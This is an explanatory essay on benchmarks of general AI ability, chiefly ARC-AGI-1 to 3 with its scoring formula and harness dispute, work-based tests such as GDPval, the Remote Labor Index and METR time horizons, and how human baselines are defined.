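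Language models did poorly on the first set for years. In 2020, the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models scored lower, with 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet's figures (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

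AI systems took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. It describes how a developer could have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles would be unfamiliar. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as numbers and correctly reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt didn't explain the color code. The model had evidently seen the format before, but this doesn't show how many similar puzzles it had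 trained on or how much they raised its score.

A model may also answer correctly with a poor grasp of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore returns to ARC-AGI-1 to examine whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, infer the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

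To keep the games distinct, the designers used a rough version of the idea behind Chollet's formula. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier opening levels. Random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 attempts. Random play therefore scores close to zero on this benchmark.

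Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder, and many depend on mechanics that the public ones lack, so practice on the public games is of limited use.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize calculates it as follows:

1. For each level the agent finishes, count its actions. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning is free.
2. Divide the human baseline for that level by the agent's count.
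3. Square the result.
4. Cut anything above 1.15 down to 1.15.
5. Average the levels of each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and a game's score can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to finished levels.
6. Average the games.

If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's number of actions,

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

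An agent that takes 1.5 times as many actions as the human on every level has a ratio of 1/1.5, or 0.67, which gives 0.44 when squared. Every level has the same score, so the weights make no difference and the agent gets 44% overall. If it fails the last level of a six-level game, it loses 6 of the 21 units of weight, and its score for that game falls to 32%.

| Agent's actions compared with the baseline | Plain ratio | Level score |
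|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 200% | 115% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 67% | 44% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 25% |
| Five times as many | 20% | 4% |

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* has the cap inside the square, as min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², which would allow a level to score 132%. The accompanying text and the official documentation both give a maximum of 115%, so the cap belongs outside the square.

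The difference affects how far good levels can make up for a bad one. If an agent reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game, under the official rule it can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If the cap were applied before squaring, it could take about 127% more. Even under the official rule, a perfect score doesn't require an agent to match the baseline on every level, although *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes it that way.

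### Squaring and capping

The designers adapted the score from a robot navigation measure that compares the robot's path with the shortest possible one. They replaced the shortest path with a human result and squared the ratio. Without the square, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which they thought too generous to a system that acts haphazardly until it wins.

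Squaring makes the percentages easy to misread. An agent that scores 44%, which sounds like less than half of human ability, may have taken 50% more moves than a human. The exponent is also somewhat arbitrary, since cubing the ratio would discourage blundering even more and reduce the same agent's score to 30%.

Together, the square and the cap also lower the scores of inconsistent players. If an agent takes half as many actions as the baseline on half the levels and twice as many on the rest, it scores 115% on the first group and 25% on the second. Its average is 70% if the levels have equal weight, while an agent that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%. The steady agent may not learn more efficiently, especially when luck in the first few moves can determine how long a level takes.

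The argument for a cap is that a single shortcut could otherwise outweigh all the other results. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a way to use 2, the squared ratio is 100, or 10,000%. But a cap at 115% gives an agent that uses half as many actions as people the same score as one that uses 7% fewer. The benchmark can therefore show that a machine has passed the human baseline, but little about how far.

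To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human median on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the effect on scores as negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. This overlooks the later levels, which the agent never reaches, so a slow starter that would have played them well gets no credit for them.

### What the human baseline represents

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the result of the median finisher, or the slower of the two middle finishers when their number is even. The old baseline partly measured luck, because on at least one level an early choice made without enough information could make the best result impossible. A single unusually efficient player could also set a standard that hardly anyone else met. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap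 on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer rule out a perfect total.

The two changes raised scores by only about 0.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the choice of baseline doesn't matter, because the models of the time finished few levels and would have scored close to zero under either rule. The choice could matter a lot for a stronger system. If the second-best person took 20 actions and the median finisher took 30, an agent that took 30 would score 44% against the second-best person and 100% against the median.

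The baseline did not change on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people finish a level, the new rule still selects the second-best of them. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the final level, which has the greatest weight.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only the games that at least two of roughly ten testers completed, so the 100% follows from how it selected them. If each of ten testers had a 20% chance of completing a game, the game would still have about a 62% chance of meeting that threshold. In ARC Prize's table of the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 14 completed the game labelled bp35.

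More time or a larger reward might have raised the 42% completion rate, so it doesn't establish the most that people can do. Players had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. They earned $5 for each game they completed in a 90-minute session, so moving on from a hard game could pay better than persisting. Across the whole study, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, which means many players stopped well before the 20-minute prompt.

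The median finisher, who can be a different person on each level, performs much better than the average player. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

A score of 100% falls short of optimal play. The designers separately estimate the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game. Even the best first attempts take more actions, because newcomers use some to work out the rules. A player who matched that minimum on a first attempt would usually have been lucky, so it is a poor standard for judging how well anyone learns.

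### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. A much simpler system had already scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a 2025 preview. It was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen, and it made progress mostly by exploring widely until it happened to win. Newer language models still scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

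Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls a model's memory, tools and input during a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses the company's own system to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

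| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, while the 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could complete the games. Instead, it found that a leading model tends either to fail to work out how a game works or, once it has, to play about as efficiently as a person.

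Machines now need fewer actions than people, but they still cost more. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Entrants in the annual ARC Prize competition work under tighter limits because they must publish their code and run their systems without internet access, which rules out the leading commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, in the 2026 results the foundation announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for its grand prize. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

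*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, whose agents learn during play. They test a guess about a game with a short series of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics processor. It didn't train on the test games, though one version used a model that Frieder had further trained beforehand. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements rather than one breakthrough.

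### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-6.2 Astra gains 30 points from a change of harness, so a fair test depends on which harness is used. At first, ARC Prize published official scores only from a minimal setup. It argued that an AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task, and its own trials showed how much such help could distort the results. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, which had supplied a strategy that worked only for some games.

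OpenAI objected in July that the minimal setup was distorting the results. The setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew too long, the setup deleted the oldest moves too. Bigio and Sanders switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

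Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings make companies' models harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

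The adapter seems the better choice for comparing a machine with people, because it preserves the machine's reasoning from one move to the next. Human players remembered theirs, and erasing a person's thoughts after each key press would be a poor way to test their ability to learn. The standard harness is better for showing how well models manage with the same simple means. It also lets everyone read the notes the models keep, while the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

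Results from custom harnesses on the public games are much weaker evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models. But when the first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran a stronger one and kept the better result, whereas human players had only one attempt. ARC Prize has shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

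### Did the machines learn faster, or know more?

By the benchmark's measure, the best models now learn these games more efficiently than the median finisher. It is harder to establish whether they are more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by priors and experience, while the benchmark's score counts only the experience a player gains within the game. The score leaves out anything a model learned beforehand, which may include billions of pages of text and practice on many other games.

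The designers try to make that history irrelevant by keeping most of the games private and unlike existing ones. Chollet's original rule, from 2019, was stricter. He wrote that a test built on innate human knowledge shouldn't be used for AI systems with more extensive priors. Taken literally, this would exclude every large language model.

There is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned during play. It used a compact notation of its own to record the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its unfinished plans, and these details were specific to games that were new to it. But the general format had been public for months, so a developer could have trained a model on many similar games, which would leave it less to learn in each new one. Without knowing what the model trained on, outsiders can't tell how much of its advantage comes from better learning and how much from better preparation.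 People also come prepared, some with years of experience playing video games, and ARC Prize doesn't adjust for either kind of preparation.

ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as an AGI, and had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was one. Its position is consistent, because failing to learn simple games as people do can be evidence against general intelligence even if succeeding isn't enough to establish it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn has neither. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can invent new ideas as well as discover rules a designer has already chosen.

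## Is doing people's jobs the right test?

Paid work is full of problems without fixed rules or definite goals. People already do it for a living, and customers judge the results. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*), in which AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. A set of Nilsson's lecture slides gives examples such as receptionist, convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer.

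### The case for using work

A work test needs no theory of the mind. An accountant can tell whether a set of accounts is in order even though psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*. A work test also leaves less guesswork about what a score predicts, because a good contract is more direct evidence that a model can draft contracts than a pass in a bar exam is. The results also matter to people with no interest in intelligence as such, because a machine that could do most jobs would change society whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

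Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job. But the employment test doesn't require such a system, since a thousand narrow programs could together do as many jobs. To test general intelligence, it has to require the same system to do all of them.

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work, a higher bar than Nilsson's, which was only acceptable work. The charter doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. It also doesn't mention physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of working hours. If those tasks also account for three-quarters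 of the hours spent on physical tasks, then physical tasks take up about 45% of all working hours. A system confined to a computer would then have to do about 90% of the non-physical work to reach half of all work.

OpenAI now puts less weight on the term "AGI". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that CEO Sam Altman published in April deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

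Economic value also leaves out some abilities. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, though they can contribute to work that does, such as writing a book or running a company. Prices also change when machines take over work. Offices once paid people to do arithmetic by hand, and now hardly any do. If machines made half of today's work almost free, that work might no longer count as economically valuable, and the machines would be no closer to doing "most" of what remained. A definition based on work therefore needs to specify a date, as does one based on human performance.

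### Four levels of skill

Morris and colleagues sort systems into levels by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, they compare a system only with literate people who are fluent in English. A lower level, "Emerging", covers systems that equal an unskilled person or do somewhat better. A general system has to reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it doesn't have to do physical tasks.

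The last column below shows how far apart the thresholds are on an invented test where skilled adults' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of these adults score between 85 and 115.

| Level | Threshold among skilled adults | Score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 100 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 119 |
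| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 135 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | About 149 if 1,000 people have the skill, 173 if a million do |

The last step is 14 points if 1,000 people have the skill and 38 points if a million do. A score that makes a machine superhuman at a rare craft could therefore leave it well behind the best people at a common one.

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions, but that OpenAI's standard is closer to "Exceptional AGI". OpenAI's charter doesn't specify by how much a machine must "outperform humans". On a lenient reading, it could mean doing slightly better than the median worker, whose score on the invented test is 35 points below the 99th percentile. Two readers could therefore disagree by that much about when a machine meets the standard.

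It also matters whether machines are compared with skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares them with adults who finished secondary school, whether or not those adults have the skill being tested. Few such adults in Britain could translate a contract into Japanese, so a machine could beat nearly all of them with a translation that no client would pay for. Comparing the machine with the median translator comes much closer to testing whether it can do the job.

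Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything. Several groups have since built tests from samples of real work.

### Judging finished work blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares documents, spreadsheets, designs and other products of office work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

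For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its name. Judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks this down into 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57% of their comparisons, because they would split the remaining wins evenly. If a tie counts as half a win, equality is 50% and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 67%, so it was already past the average professional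 in the study, at least on tasks of this kind.

A 67% score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, doesn't show that a model is better than 67% of accountants or nurses, because each task has only one human product for comparison. The score also averages over occupations, so strong results in some can hide weak results in others. OpenAI hasn't always published the score. GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on puzzle games, but according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, the company reported no GDPval result for it.

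### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, musical arrangements and 3D models of jewellery. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

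Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether the machine passes. It passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The machine's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

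The best rate at launch in October 2025 was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' latest leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

The rise from 2.5% to 21.25% reflects better testing conditions as well as better models. Brand and Burnham note that the first models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer setup allows up to 24 hours and supplies more than 30 professional applications, along with a second AI agent that criticizes the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. A freelancer also has proper software and time to revise, so the newer results aren't unfair.

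Failures in the early tests were often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, with some projects in both groups. Later models can fail in ways that are harder to notice. When asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to see this, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety still uses human judges. Its automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%.

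The RLI compares a machine with a whole group of specialists, because each project's standard comes from someone who does that kind of work for a living. An architect who can't arrange music would fail the music projects, and most people would probably pass very few projects of any kind. An automation rate of 21.25% therefore measures how much of this work a machine could take over from the freelance market, but it doesn't show whether the machine is more or less capable than any one freelancer.

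### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model becomes unreliable at it. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly about software, that took people from a few seconds to many hours. METR timed more than 800 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. The attempts took about 2,500 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it.

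METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only ten minutes.

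The halfway point is useful for comparing models because it is where the data fix the curve most firmly. At 99%, a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. But few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, and a stricter rule shortens the horizon considerably. Solving the formula for an 80% chance gives

*h*₈₀ = *h* / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

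Models have shown both small and large gaps between their 50% and 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. In November 2025, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. Which model could handle longer tasks therefore depended on the reliability required. By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough for its measurements. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours.

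The method also assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for machines. GDPval's results fit this assumption, since the models won most often on tasks under two hours. But on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so it doesn't calculate a time horizon for that benchmark. Current models can finish hours of digital art or coding in minutes, but still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how long a task a model can handle in other kinds of work.

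### Good enough for the client

None of these measures requires the best possible product. GDPval tests whether a judge likes the machine's work as much as one professional's, the RLI whether a reasonable client would accept it, and METR whether it passes the checks for the task. The route planner in the earlier example would keep the job with a 103 km tour, even though a 100 km tour exists.

For much of this work, nobody could say what the best product would be. If a tree-care company orders a one-minute advertisement to build trust in its brand, many different films could do that equally well. Other jobs have exact answers. In a payroll, even one wrong salary is unacceptable to the person who receives it. A work test applies the standards of the people who pay for the work, so it requires perfection on some tasks and tolerates minor flaws on others.

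Like the capped score on ARC-AGI-3, the RLI's automation rate can't measure how far a machine has passed the human standard. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human products in GDPval with those of stronger and stronger models. That could avoid the ceiling, but GDPval would then no longer compare models with people. The RLI's second score rates systems by comparing their products with each other. The human level is fixed at 1,000 points, and machines can score higher.

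### What a sample of tasks leaves out

The most serious objection to these tests is that they remove much of what makes a job difficult. GDPval's prompts contain everything the worker needs to know, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants, which spreadsheet is current and whom to ask about it. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what had been left out.

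People need context too. When METR timed a handful of real changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. So a machine that matches a skilled newcomer may still be far behind the employee it would replace. This also suggests that a company could reduce this disadvantage by giving the machine the same files and history its staff have.

Defenders of work tests can reply that some real work is self-contained. Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelance projects than for office jobs. Benchmark designers can also include the disorder of real work. In APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. In February 2026, its top score was 30% and GDPval's was 74%, even though APEX-Agents tasks take people less time. HiL-Bench, run by Scale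 Labs, tests whether a model notices missing information and asks for it. The best score is about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

Results from inside a real organization are less encouraging than GDPval's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks can't show how models would do across the whole economy, but they are a useful check on tests designed to be easy to grade.

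Learning on the job is harder to add to a benchmark. Each GDPval task is separate, so a model gets no credit for remembering what a client disliked last month. A new employee may be worth hiring because of how good they will be in a year, and a one-day test can't measure that. Nilsson's original proposal already includes this kind of learning, since he wanted systems that could learn jobs as people do. The objection is therefore stronger against testing a sample of tasks than against defining human-level AI by the ability to do people's jobs.

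Responsibility combines two requirements. One is legal, because a surgeon or an auditor has to answer for the result, and a machine can't lose its licence. This requirement comes from institutions, and a machine could have a surgeon's skill without meeting it. The other is reliability, which is part of being able to do the job. When professionals reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. If a model lost 60% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, it would make a disastrous mistake in roughly one task out of 55. An average win rate doesn't show how serious the losses are. The human work wasn't reviewed this way, though, so the study doesn't show how much safer the professionals who produced it were.

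The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake if the aim is to track the best models. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for finding work that machines can't yet do, but the score is a poor estimate of how much of the economy's work they can do.

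Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on GDPval or the RLI wouldn't mean machines could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

### Ability, cost and a contract

Employers may also leave a capable machine unused. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, because laws, customs and safety concerns can delay its use. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks ability.

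Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, by Anthropic's estimate, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. These robots would count as substantial progress towards AGI if it is defined by ability, but as almost none if it is defined by the labour that machines actually replace.

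With office work, checking can cost more than the machine. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But an expert took 109 minutes to review each product. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time for someone who tries the model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

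With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, trying the model first made the work slower. The formula understates the model's benefit by assuming that the expert starts again whenever the model's version is worse, although the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing products was that they were acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the expert misses, which would reduce the benefit.

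For several years, a large amount of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. That definition would exclude a general system that earned little but might include a narrow, very profitable one.

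In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer decide whether the company had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. The published terms didn't specify what test the panel should use. The companies replaced this arrangement in April 2026, agreeing that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them.

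## Which people set the human baseline?

The tests described so far compare machines with very different groups of people. DeepMind wants a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, Morris and colleagues use percentiles of people who have the relevant skill, METR times experienced professionals, and ARC-AGI-3 uses the median of the players who finish a level. Other benchmarks rely on a single person. Some use a composite of the best human result on each task, which may not match the performance of any real person.

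### How a composite differs from a person

Suppose that three people each try the same three puzzles.

| | Puzzle A | Puzzle B | Puzzle C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Solved | Solved | Failed | 67% |
| Ben | Solved | Failed | Failed | 33% |
| Cara | Failed | Failed | Solved | 33% |
| Composite | Solved | Solved | Solved | 100% |

The median person scores 33%, the average is 44%, the best person scores 67% and the composite scores 100%. A machine that solves A and B does as well as Ana and twice as well as Ben or Cara. On a chart that uses the composite's 100% as human performance, the machine would still look well below human level.

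A composite also rises with the number of people tested, even if none of them is any better than the rest. If each person has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle, independently of the others, the share of puzzles that at least one of *n* people solves is on average

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 50%, the composite is 75% for two people, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. It rises more slowly when some puzzles are much harder than others, but it can't fall as more people take part.

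Pooling results raises machine scores too. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best entry in the 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, while the entries together solved 49%. Comparing a human composite with one machine therefore gives the humans the advantage of pooling.

Composites are useful for ruling out impossible questions as the reason a machine failed, since somebody has solved each puzzle they count as solved. But they don't show how often people solve it.

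### Where ARC-AGI-2's 100% comes from

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* explains that this score means at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, not that any one person solved them all. Machines also get two attempts.

The figure comes from a study of 407 members of the public. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid to fill in, and a puzzle could qualify if two people each got at least one of its grids right. So some puzzles "solved by two people" may be ones those two only partly solved.

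Average human scores are much lower than 100%. Participants solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. For the puzzles that the designers kept, Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of attempts succeeded, or 75% when they average puzzle by puzzle. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60%.

The leaderboard scores machines on 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which are harder than many of the others in the collection. In the paper's chart of how many people solved each puzzle, the average for this set is about 4.8. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, which implies an average success rate of 53% or lower. This is only an estimate, because Chollet and colleagues say that between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle. If an average of seven people attempted the semi-private puzzles, the success rate would be 69%.

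The testing conditions probably lowered all these averages. The study counted a puzzle as attempted even if the participant skipped it after six seconds, and, as in the ARC-AGI-3 study, participants could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting. The session was also too short for anyone to score 100%. People attempted 26 test grids per session on average, far fewer than the full set contains, so the study doesn't show whether any one person could solve all 120 puzzles.

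At the end of 2025, whether machines had caught up with humans depended on which human figure was used. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a harness that repeatedly revised its answers, at $31 per puzzle. That was just over half of the panel's 100%, but about level with the estimated average tester. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the best commercial systems of the time as "far below the human baseline", although it also cites the 62% success rate, only eight points above Gemini's score. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is now well above every estimate of the average and still below the panel's score.

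That score also suggests that people failed so many puzzles because they missed answers that could be found. If most of the puzzles had been ambiguous, with several reasonable answers of which the designers accepted only one, even a perfect reasoner would often have guessed wrong. The model could still have scored well on such puzzles if it had somehow learned the designers' preferences.

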